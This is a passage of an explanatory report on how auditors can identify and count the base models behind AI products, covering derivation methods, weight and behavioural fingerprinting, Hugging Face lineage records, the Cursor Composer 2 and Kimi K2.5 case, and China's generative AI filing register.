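# How to find out which base models lie behind AI products, and how many there are

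## Base models, derivatives and the products built on them

In March 2026 the software company Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2, a coding model it sells under its own name, on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Kimi K2.5 is the base model here, meaning a model that its developer trained from random starting weights and that other models or products are built on. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. Because training a base model can cost this much, many companies start from an existing model. An auditor, who might work for a regulator or a large customer, wants to know which base model lies behind a given product and how many lie behind a whole market of products.

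Companies do not always say which base model their products use. After a seven-month joint investigation of Chinese models in American products, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned that companies can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

### Weights, tokenizers and random starts

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, has about seven billion of them, stored in a file of roughly 15 gigabytes. The numbers form rectangular tables (matrices) arranged in layers. Software turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through one layer after another and reads the result from the last one. Anyone who has the file can run, copy or alter the model. A model whose developer publishes the file is called "open-weight".

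The tokenizer turns text into numbers by splitting it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looking each one up in a fixed vocabulary. The model then gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model's input and output matrices have an entry for each token in the vocabulary, so a company that changes the tokenizer has to retrain them, and most keep the original. The tokenizer is therefore a clue to the base model, but a weak one, because unrelated developers can adopt the same tokenizer.

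Before training starts, the developer fills the model's matrices with random numbers, a step called random initialisation. A "seed" determines which numbers come out. Training then adjusts these weights to predict text better, but some trace of the starting numbers remains. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to untrained models. One model with 1.2 billion parameters gave the same token, out of tens of thousands, as its top prediction for 6.35% of the longest sequences. With a different seed, the most common top prediction was another token, at 10.2%. The effect was faint in a small Llama-type model, where the most common top predictions were below 0.1%. These biases persist through training, and Li and colleagues used them to tell apart models that differed only in their seed.

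*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if they began from separate random initialisations, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. A derivative has no random initialisation of its own, because its developer made its weights from another model's weights. Its lineage is the chain of models leading back to a random initialisation.

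### From base model to product

A company can get from a base model to a product by several routes, and often combines them.

| Route | What the company does | What it keeps | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new data | The architecture, usually the tokenizer, and most of the structure in the weights | Many or all weights, mostly by small amounts; behaviour, sometimes a great deal |
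| LoRA | Trains small extra matrices and adds them to the model | Every original weight, as long as the extra matrices stay separate | Behaviour, through the added matrices |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | The architecture and a share of each parent's weights | Every weight that differs between the parents |
| Pruning | Removes weights or whole layers | The remaining weights | Size, and often some quality |
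| Quantization | Stores each weight with fewer bits | The approximate value of every weight and nearly all behaviour | Precision and file size |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs | Habits of answering from the teacher, but none of its weights | The student's weights and behaviour |
| Wrapping | Sends users' requests to someone else's model | The whole model | Instructions, interface and name |
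| Routing | Chooses among several models for each request | Whichever model it chooses, whole | The model that answers, from one request to the next |
| Reselling | Passes requests on to models that others run, as a relay | The whole model, if the relay delivers what it advertises | The seller, the price and sometimes the model itself |

Fine-tuning can change a base model very little or involve extensive further training. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between Meta's Llama 2 and Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Llemma is also a derivative of Llama 2, but according to Zhu and colleagues it was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2.

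LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to fine-tune a model. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. A company using LoRA leaves those unchanged and trains two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, then adds their product to the original. It trains only 65,536 numbers. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters than full fine-tuning on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A company that publishes only the thin matrices has to tell users which base model to attach them to. If it adds them to the base model permanently, the result looks like any other fine-tuned model.

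Merging is arithmetic on files and needs no training. With base weights B and two fine-tuned versions W₁ and W₂, one common recipe is

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B),

which starts from the base model and adds a portion of what each version learned. Monarch-7B, for instance, combines three parents in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Parents of a merge normally descend from one base model, so a merge tangles the family tree without adding a base model to the count.

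Pruned models usually need more training to recover lost performance, so a derivative can be several steps removed from its base model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) includes one such family, which starts with Llama-2-7b. Pruning gives a smaller model, further training on general text turns that into Sheared-Llama, and fine-tuning on chat data gives a fourth model. Quantization changes a model much less. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.998 between a 4.4-gigabyte quantized copy of Mistral-7B and the full-precision original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

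When a model is distilled, meaning trained on the answers of another "teacher" model, one auditor could trace it to its base model and another to its teacher, both with sound evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on answers from its own model R1. The resulting model's weights descend from Qwen, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that its shared-base score with the original was still 0.999 or above. The style of its answers comes from R1. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, examined twelve public descendants of this model and a smaller sibling, and identified R1 as the teacher in all twelve from text alone.

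A student model can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. In earlier experiments, a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal could transmit that preference through data from which the researchers had removed every explicit mention of the animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that this transfer does not require the teacher and student to share a random initialisation, training data or an architecture.

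Wrapping, routing and reselling a model do not change its weights, and they give an auditor no file to examine. The user sees only a name and a chat window. The wrapper's instructions, which the model receives before the user's message, may tell it to identify itself by the product's name.

### Three meanings of "the same base model"

Two products may share weight ancestry, meaning that their models' weights descend from the same random initialization. They may currently run on the same model, with identical weights. Or they may only behave alike, because one model was trained on the other's outputs or both were trained on much the same data.

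The count depends on whether the auditor is counting base models, their derivatives or the products built on them. Suppose three developers have separately trained the base models Nova, Orbit and Pico, and five products are on sale.

| Product | What runs behind it | Group by ancestry | Group by model served now | Group by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acorn | A wrapper around Nova | Nova | Nova | Nova-like |
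| Birch | A wrapper that buys Nova through a relay | Nova | Nova | Nova-like |
| Cedar | Its own fine-tuned copy of Nova | Nova | Cedar's model | Nova-like |
| Dogwood | Orbit, fine-tuned on Nova's answers | Orbit | Dogwood's model | Nova-like |
| Elm | Pico, unaltered | Pico | Pico | Pico-like |
| **Count** | | **3** | **4** | **2** |

If Birch's relay switches from Nova to Pico, all three totals stay the same, but Birch moves into Elm's group in every column. A count is therefore of little use without a date and a list of the products in each group.

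Licensing obligations normally depend on a model's ancestry, since a licence on open weights can also set terms for modified copies. Cedar has to comply with Nova's licence even though nobody else serves Cedar's exact model. Dogwood is an exception because it contains none of Nova's weights. However, Jang and colleagues note that some providers now prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models, and a breach of that rule leaves evidence in the trained model's behaviour.

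When someone finds a security flaw in a model, responders first need a list of the products connected to the hosted model now, and straight afterwards a list of the model's descendants. Suppose someone finds a way to make Nova leak private data, and its developer repairs the hosted model at noon. Acorn is then safe, and so is Birch if its relay uses the repaired version. Cedar remains vulnerable because it still runs its old copy.

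Safety testing calls for the behavioural meaning, because the tester wants to know whether a second product could fail where the first one passed. Models with separate ancestry can still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found repetitive answers to open-ended questions across more than 70 models, and suggested shared data pipelines or contamination with other models' text as possible causes. Distillation may also contribute. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) treats it as likely that most leading models have already learned from one another's outputs and designs its method accordingly, but this is a suspicion and nobody has measured its extent.

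Behavioural similarity is also a matter of degree, so the behavioural count is the hardest of the three to establish. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave models 250 prompts and compared their 20 most likely next tokens for each, read near the model's last layer. The score for a pair of models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. Models with no known relationship scored 0.22 on average, and fine-tuned models scored 0.39 with their own base models. Models that shared training data but no weights scored highest, at 0.48. The two higher averages rest on only three pairs each, so their order could change. An auditor who inferred ancestry from similar answers would have been wrong about the pairs that shared only training data. Any behavioural count needs a threshold, which the auditor has to choose and state.

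### What an auditor can see

Evidence about a product's base model comes in four kinds. One is records, such as model descriptions, contracts, legal filings and technical reports. They are easy to read and may name the base model outright, but they depend on someone having written down the truth. Hugging Face is the main public site for open-weight models. According to its *Hub documentation*, a publisher can declare a base model and one of four relations to it: finetune, adapter (which covers LoRA), merge or quantized. There is no label for distillation. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the declaration is optional and unverified.

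An auditor with access to a model's weights can compare them with those of candidate base models. This comparison gives the best evidence of ancestry, but it does not reveal a distillation teacher, and the weights the auditor examines may differ from those used to serve customers.

Some services return more than text, such as the probabilities of the most likely next tokens or the number of tokens in a request. If the same paragraph comes to 212 tokens on one service and 240 on another, the two probably use different tokenizers. A matching tokenizer is much weaker evidence of a shared base model. When Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base model of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model from tokenizer and size alone, the result was the general-purpose Qwen model instead of the correct mathematics version.

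Often the auditor can only send requests and read the replies. Liu and colleagues call this "black-box" access. They call access to limited internal information "grey-box" and full access to the model "white-box". In each setting the auditor looks for a fingerprint, a measurable trait of the weights or answers that survives modification well enough to identify the base model. A watermark, unlike a fingerprint, is added deliberately, and an auditor can seldom count on one.

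### When a similarity score counts as a match

In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued over the number alone for days, until it appeared beside the scores of unrelated models, which ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Those scores form a null distribution, which is the range of similarity that unrelated models produce. Auditors judge a suspected match against that range.

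The unrelated pairs used for comparison must resemble the suspected pair in everything except the relationship at issue. Wu and colleagues compared models' predictions for mismatched prompts, where any overlap is accidental. The overlap averaged 0.089 when two models had the same tokenizer and 0.054 when they did not. An auditor who compares a suspected pair that shares a tokenizer with unrelated pairs that don't will therefore overestimate the evidence that the suspected pair is related.

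A p-value turns the comparison into one number. It is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the two models were in fact unrelated. With n comparable unrelated pairs, of which k score as high as the suspected pair or higher, a simple estimate is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

If none of 99 unrelated pairs scores as high as the pair being tested, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. This is the lowest p-value that 99 pairs can give, so the auditor needs more unrelated pairs to get a lower one.

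A p-value of 0.01 means that unrelated models would produce a result at least this extreme 1% of the time, though people commonly misread it as a 1% chance that the models are unrelated. If an auditor tests 1,000 unrelated pairs and declares a match whenever p is 0.01 or less, about ten of them will be false matches. If the market also contains ten real matches and the test catches them all, about half of the declared matches are wrong. A large p-value does not prove that two models are unrelated either, since heavy modification or a weak test can hide a real relationship.

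The meaning of a small p-value depends on the null hypothesis, which sets out what the auditor means by "unrelated". Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. Rejecting it shows common ancestry, but not whether the first model came from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third. In a comparison of text, "unrelated" usually means no connection of any kind, so shared training data can be enough to reject the null hypothesis.

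## What public records reveal about shared base models

An audit starts with public records such as company statements, model cards, licence notices, settings pages and API responses. The auditor saves a dated copy of each, because companies edit their pages and can switch models without notice.

### Where to look first

Company statements include launch posts, technical reports, documentation and employees' public replies. "Post-training" and "continued pretraining" both mean further training of an existing model, so a company that describes only those has left out where the model came from. When Cursor released its first Composer model in October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Cursor hadn't said in the announcement whether it had trained the model from scratch. Someone then asked Cursor researcher Sasha Rush directly whether Composer was a fine-tuned open model, and Rush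 replied, "Our primary focus is on RL post-training." RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. In an audit, a reply like that counts as neither an admission nor a denial. Cognition, the company behind the coding tool Windsurf, disclosed a little more about its SWE-1.5 model. It wrote that it had started from "a strong open-source model" but didn't name that model.

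If the model is on Hugging Face, the auditor turns to its model card, the page on which the publisher describes it. The whole card is worth reading, because a publisher can leave the base-model field empty and still mention the base model further down. The configuration file can also help. Most working language models on the site have one, because Hugging Face's standard software needs it to rebuild the model's architecture before loading the weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the file for a model called rockchatbot, which includes the entry `"_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small"`. This entry points to the model's parent, but a publisher can edit or delete it. It also gives only the immediate parent, so the auditor looks up the parent in the same way, then the parent's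 parent, until there is no further parent on record. The last model may be a base model, or it may be a derivative whose publisher didn't record its parent.

Some open-weight licences require products to credit the model, so its name may appear on an "about" page, a legal page or in a file that comes with an app. A model's own licence can also be a clue to its base model. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents eight automatic checks for models on Hugging Face, one of which flags those that claim Meta's Llama 2 or Llama 3 licence but have no official Llama model in their recorded ancestry. The publisher may have chosen the wrong licence by mistake or left a Llama ancestor out of the record. Comparing the model's weights with Llama's would show which.

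A product's settings page may list the models that users can choose from. Cursor offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), so a single product can have several base models. Own-brand names are less helpful for identifying them. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) gives the menu name of one of Cursor's later models as "cursor-composer-2-5", which doesn't indicate its base model.

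Finally, the auditor sends the service some ordinary requests. Many model services return a structured record with each answer that includes a model name. Repeating the request every few weeks can reveal a change of model. But the company decides what name appears in the record, and can put its own brand there. Asking the chatbot which model it runs on is even less reliable, because the company can instruct it what to say.

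### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 and, as eWeek reported, left Kimi out of the launch. Within hours a developer posting as Fynn had found a lead. Fynn set up a proxy, a program that sits between an app and the internet, and sent Cursor's traffic through it. According to VentureBeat, one of the outgoing requests contained this identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

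Anysphere makes Cursor. In the model ID, "kimi-k2p5" evidently stands for Kimi K2.5 and "rl" for reinforcement learning, while "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. Fynn wrote, "At least rename the model ID," in a post that drew 2.6 million views. The Decoder instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model, but it names the same base model.

The identifier was a strong lead but not proof, because an identifier is only a label that somebody at the company typed. It was also visible only briefly, because Cursor soon blocked this kind of interception in Composer 2, as it had in Composer 1.5. Anyone who began an audit the following week, or who looked only at ordinary API replies, would probably have found nothing.

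Both companies confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, did so within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger wrote, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". Moonshot AI then congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation", and that Cursor had access under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models for others. Their agreement is good evidence because Cursor had reason to play down the connection, while Moonshot stood to benefit from emphasising it.

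Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and that the rest was Cursor's own training. VentureBeat and eWeek both report this as a share of total compute, while The Decoder reports it as a share of "pretraining", which excludes the reinforcement learning that came afterwards. The only evidence for the figure is Robinson's statement. Composer 2's weights descend from Kimi K2.5 regardless of how much training Cursor added.

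The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that training. Cursor's research team first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on mostly code. It ran most of this stage on sequences of 32,000 tokens, extended them to 256,000, and finished with a short round of training on specific coding tasks. The team then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, allowing every parameter in the model to change. It also added some new layers that help the model produce text faster, and initialized them with random numbers. This small part of Composer 2 doesn't come from Kimi K2.5, but the model as a whole is still a derivative of it.

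Cursor considered several open models before choosing Kimi K2.5. Its report gives scores for three of them, all from Chinese developers.

| Candidate | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | Error in tracking edits to a file (lower is better) | Error in predicting Cursor's own code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
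| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because it had strong results overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. When candidates are this close, a company could easily pick a different base model for its next version. If a company publishes a shortlist but not its choice, an auditor can start by comparing the product with the models on the shortlist.

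Cursor became more open about its base models after March. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named Kimi K2.5 and thanked the team behind it. Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, and this time the launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, named the base model. It is the same checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that Cursor had used for Composer 2, so a count of base models has one entry for both versions.

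handyai puts Cursor's own share of the compute at 85% for Composer 2.5. If this figure and Robinson's measure the same thing, Cursor's training went from three times the compute of the Kimi base to between five and six times. Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If Cursor moves its users to that model, the product will have a new base model under the same brand, and any record that links Cursor to Kimi will be out of date.

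### Tenet and other American products

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, named Tenet's base model when it introduced Tenet on 20 August 2026. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes the model as "a Kimi K3 base" that Harvey post-trained with Fireworks. Kimi K3 is a later open-weight model from Moonshot. Fireworks and Moonshot have published matching accounts. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as the unmodified Kimi K3 on a held-out part of Harvey's legal benchmark, and Moonshot's Kimi site describes Tenet as a version of K3 adapted for legal work.

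These statements establish which model Tenet was built on, but not which model answers a given Harvey customer. According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey had spent years sending customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and launched Tenet as a research preview. *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, puts Harvey's customers at more than 1,300 organisations and 100,000 lawyers, but they should not all be counted as users of Kimi K3. An auditor would have to ask Harvey what share of requests goes to Tenet.

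*Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites Harvey's choice as a sign of the growing appeal of Chinese open-weight models. In March 2026 VentureBeat argued that American companies had few alternatives to these models. Meta had delayed its largest Llama 4 model indefinitely, Google's Gemma 3 stopped at 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's largest open model used only 5.1 billion parameters per token, against 32 billion for Kimi K2.5. Cursor's shortlist fits this explanation. But two companies, Cursor and Harvey, are little evidence of a trend, and companies that use an American model without announcing it attract less press. VentureBeat also lists Perplexity, CodeRabbit, Factory and Greptile as companies that were integrating Nemotron 3 Super, from the American chipmaker Nvidia. If all four put it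 into their products, it would be another shared base model, though it has received much less attention.

### Counts from Hugging Face and from hosted models

Individual cases show that products share base models. To find out how common this is, researchers have used records that cover many models, and Hugging Face has the most. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models, all that were public on the site at the time. Hugging Face's interface returns at most 1,000 models per list, so the researchers paged through many lists to collect the data. They then linked each model to its declared parent, which produced family trees with base models at the roots.

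The family trees vary widely in size and shape. The study also found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent model to child, often in breach of the parent's terms. A permissive licence on a derived model is therefore poor evidence about its ancestor.

These records cover public uploads of every kind, including image and audio models, abandoned experiments and files that no product has ever used. A base model with thousands of descendants is popular with people who upload models, but it may not be popular with companies that sell products. The number of trees is also a poor estimate of the number of base models, because a derivative with no declared parent looks like the root of a new tree and inflates the count.

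Download counts are a better, though still indirect, measure of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracks weekly Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Google, Meta and OpenAI once dominated, but their share fell sharply as independent developers and community groups gained. Chinese companies, led by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, also gained in 2025. The study describes new intermediaries who mainly quantize and adapt other developers' base models. Hugging Face counts downloads of these versions under the intermediaries' names, so ranking publishers by downloads makes the supply of base models look more varied than it is.

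Download counts on Hugging Face are a weak measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers, while automated software may download the same file every night for a test. Products that run on closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, require no download from Hugging Face.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted requests to open-weight models. They work on AI Ping, which sends customers' requests to companies hosting these models, and they sampled its logs from the last three months of 2025. Their published figures cover 16 model families.

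| Families, from most to least used | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Top one | 32.0% |
| Top two | 57.3% |
| Top three | 70.0% |
| Top five | 87.4% |

By the measure that Li and colleagues used, usage was as concentrated as if about 6.5 families had received equal numbers of requests.

Requests were probably more concentrated by base model than by family. The most used family was DeepSeek V3/R1, followed by DeepSeek V3.2, which the study lists separately. If V3.2's weights descend from V3's, one base model received 57.3% of the requests. Merging only those two entries lowers the equivalent number from about 6.5 to about 4.4, and merging any other families that share a base model would lower it further.

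The same study shows why a catalogue of available models is a poor guide to which ones people use. Of the 29 hosts that AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek V3/R1, which got the most requests. But a fair number also offered QwQ-32B, an older Qwen model that got few. Old versions can also stay in use for a long time. Customers were still sending requests to Qwen2.5-72B after later Qwen releases, possibly because a company that has tested its software with one version has little reason to change. An audit of only the newest versions would miss those customers.

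Li and colleagues warn that their figures describe a sample from one platform and are not global market shares. The sample contains no closed models, and AI Ping's customers may differ from those of other services.

### How much of the record is missing

All the family trees depend on what publishers choose to enter. Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the fields for licence and method of derivation were empty. Han and colleagues ran their eight checks on 908,449 models and found at least one problem in 55.46% of them. The problems range from minor omissions to possible legal conflicts, and Han and colleagues present them as warnings rather than legal findings. Their more specific results are easier to use. Of the models produced with LoRA and other adapters, 56.67% had no licence. In 8.05% of fine-tuning links, the model's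 licence differed from its parent's.

When the base_model field is empty, the text of the model card may still name the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) measured how often it does, using HuggingBench, a benchmark that other researchers had built from a December 2024 copy of Hugging Face with 1.2 million models. One of HuggingBench's tasks is to find the base model of a derivative. The task has 2,055 test cases, of which 94% are fine-tuned models. HuggingBench leaves out the block of the card that can contain the base_model field and keeps only the text below it.

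The creators had tested methods that ignore the cards and learn from the network of links among models, datasets, users and organisations. The best of these, TransE, gives each item a position in an abstract space and learns a shift that should lead from a derivative's position to its base model's. To answer a test case, it applies the shift and ranks every candidate by how close it is to the resulting point. Podstawski compared TransE with a method that needs no training. It extracts every model name from the card and ranks the names in order of appearance.

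The study scored both by mean reciprocal rank. Each test case scores 1 if the correct base model comes first in the ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, or 0 if it is absent. The final score is the average:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N),

where N is the number of test cases. With three cases in which the correct model comes first, second and nowhere, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

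| Method | Correct base model ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Names from the card text | 54.2% | 0.542 |
| Trained graph method (TransE) | 44.2% | 0.549 |
| Names from the card, then TransE's ranking | not given | 0.831 |

The first two scores are almost equal, but the methods fail in different ways. The correct name appeared in the card in 54.3% of cases, nearly always as the first model name, and the card reader scored zero in the rest. TransE ranked the correct model first less often, but it earned partial credit for placing it near the top.

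The two methods work well together because the network of links helps with the cards that lack the answer. Those cards make up 45.7% of the cases and account for the rise from 0.542 to 0.831, which implies an average score of about 0.63 on them. An auditor can do the same by reading the card first, then checking the publisher's other models and links if the card doesn't give the answer.

These scores probably overstate how much the records reveal. Each test case needs a known correct answer, and HuggingBench took its answers from links already recorded on Hugging Face. Publishers who declared a base model are also more likely to have mentioned it in the text. The result therefore does not extend to companies that want to hide their base model.

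Ajibode and colleagues tried to fill in empty fields automatically. They observed that developers change a model's configuration file in predictable ways when they adapt it. Settings for general text generation, such as "temperature", tend to disappear, and settings for a specific task or for quantization appear. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each missing field, using the names of the settings in each file, without their values, and the labels on the model's Hugging Face page. The classifiers predicted the type of model with 97.7% accuracy and its intended task with 91.3% accuracy.

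The paper then applied the method to 167,089 models that lacked a licence or a method of derivation. The number of chains in which every step had a known method roughly quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper calls this a 75.9% expansion, but 75.9% is the share of the final total that was newly visible. Fine-tuning had been heavily under-reported and became the most common pattern, at 56.6% of chains.

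The models in these chains already had a recorded parent. The classifiers added how the developer had made each model from its parent, and under what licence, but they did not find unknown parents, which limits their use to an auditor. Their labels are also predictions, and errors build up along a chain. If each label had a 90% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all the labels in a three-step chain would be right only 73% of the time. Predicted labels are good enough to describe Hugging Face as a whole, but not to tell a particular company that it has broken a licence.

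### Counting products instead of models

None of these studies counts commercial products. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It studied criminal uses of "uncensored" models, which lack the usual safeguards against harmful answers. A search of seven directories of AI tools identified 188 web applications with 543 models behind them, nearly three per application. Of the models, 173 were uncensored, and these came from 98 open-source models. Many uncensored models are themselves fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of others, so the number of base models must be smaller still. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier study that examined 212 malicious services and identified only eight models behind them.

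Both results fit the idea that many products share few base models. But Lin and colleagues were looking for uncensored models, which mainstream companies have reason to avoid, and the earlier study covered only malicious services. Neither ratio can be applied to office software or customer-service chatbots.

A census would need a complete list of products, which the sources above do not provide. Official registers such as China's cover only the services that companies must register by law. Elsewhere an auditor has to choose a list, such as all the products in one directory on one date, and report the products with no known base model separately. If the list has 200 products and records link 90 of them to a total of 12 base models, then at least 12 base models lie behind the 200 products. The other 110 might all run on the same 12 or add dozens more. They may also differ systematically from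 the first 90, because a company with something to hide is less likely to name its base model.

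## Rules that require companies to name the model underneath

Companies choose most of what appears in public records, but some laws, contracts and licences require them to disclose the model they use. Often only a regulator or a customer receives this information, so an auditor has to find out who receives it as well as what it contains. The main exception is China, where companies must show it to all users of the product.

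### China's public register

In China, a company that runs a generative AI model for the public files it (备案) with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. If a company's app only calls an already filed model, the company instead registers the app (登记) with the CAC's local office. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the CAC's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

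Once an app is live, its operator must display which filed or registered service it uses, including the model's name and a filing or launch number, either prominently or on the product's details page. City regulators repeat this requirement in their notices. Companies had filed 279 services in Beijing by 19 August, according to 北京日报's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and 213 in Shanghai by 11 November, according to 财联社's *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

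An auditor can look up the name and number from the product page on the CAC's public list, which shows who filed the model. Filed services have filing numbers, while registered apps have launch numbers. A launch number leads to the app's own entry, so the auditor has to rely on the displayed model name. Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, warns that the filed name may be a technical one that differs from the consumer brand, and that one provider may have filed several models or versions separately. Sabio works for AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with these procedures.

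The register has grown quickly. The earlier figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Filed services | Registered apps or functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In ten months, filings rose by two thirds and registrations more than doubled. In September and October, companies registered 224 apps and filed 133 services. Wrappers therefore seem to be increasing in number faster than models, although some of the new registrations may be for older apps whose operators registered late.

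### Why 1,245 filings are not 1,245 base models

Registration is only for apps that call a filed model without modifying it. According to Sabio, a company will generally need a full filing if it fine-tunes a model, trains a LoRA version, merges or distils models, or runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The list of filed services can therefore include base models, derivatives and unaltered copies of somebody else's model. Neither requirement depends on whether the company trained the model from scratch, which was a criterion in South Korea's programme for national models.

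Suppose the five invented products from the first section were on sale in China, and the developers of Nova, Orbit and Pico had each filed their own model. Acorn, Birch and Elm use Nova or Pico unaltered, so their operators register them. Cedar and Dogwood run fine-tuned copies of Nova and Orbit respectively, so both need their own filings. The register would then show five filed services and three registered apps, with three base models behind all of them. Cedar would show users its own name and filing number, with no mention of Nova.

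A filed service can also use more than one base model, as Apple's may. 第一财经's *国行苹果AI功能完成备案，合作方包括阿里* (2026) describes the public entry for "Apple智能", the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence. The entry lists the service's name, an Apple subsidiary in Shanghai as the company, 8 July 2026 as the filing date and Apple phones as the intended use. The newspaper's reporters, not the entry, identified Alibaba as a partner.

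A later report, ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026), relays a Reuters account, based on three unnamed people, that Apple had trained its own model with Alibaba's support and planned to combine it with Alibaba's Qwen and technology from Baidu. The role of each was unclear. On 31 October Alibaba announced that Apple would integrate Qwen into Apple Intelligence, with a release to Chinese users due in December. In Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026), an academic describes Qwen as the primary AI model in the system, which is hard to reconcile with a central role for Apple's own model. Users can choose whether to turn the Qwen features on. An auditor should record Qwen as one confirmed model behind the product and the origin of Apple's own model as unresolved.

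Names on the list can mislead in the other direction, because anyone who counted every entry with "large model" in its name would count products as models. Sabio gives 11 examples of apps registered in May and June 2026. One, from the appliance maker Gree, is called 格力智能大模型, or "Gree intelligent large model", but it is on the list of apps that call a filed model. Sabio names the app and the company in each example but not the model underneath.

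### What the Chinese regulator knows

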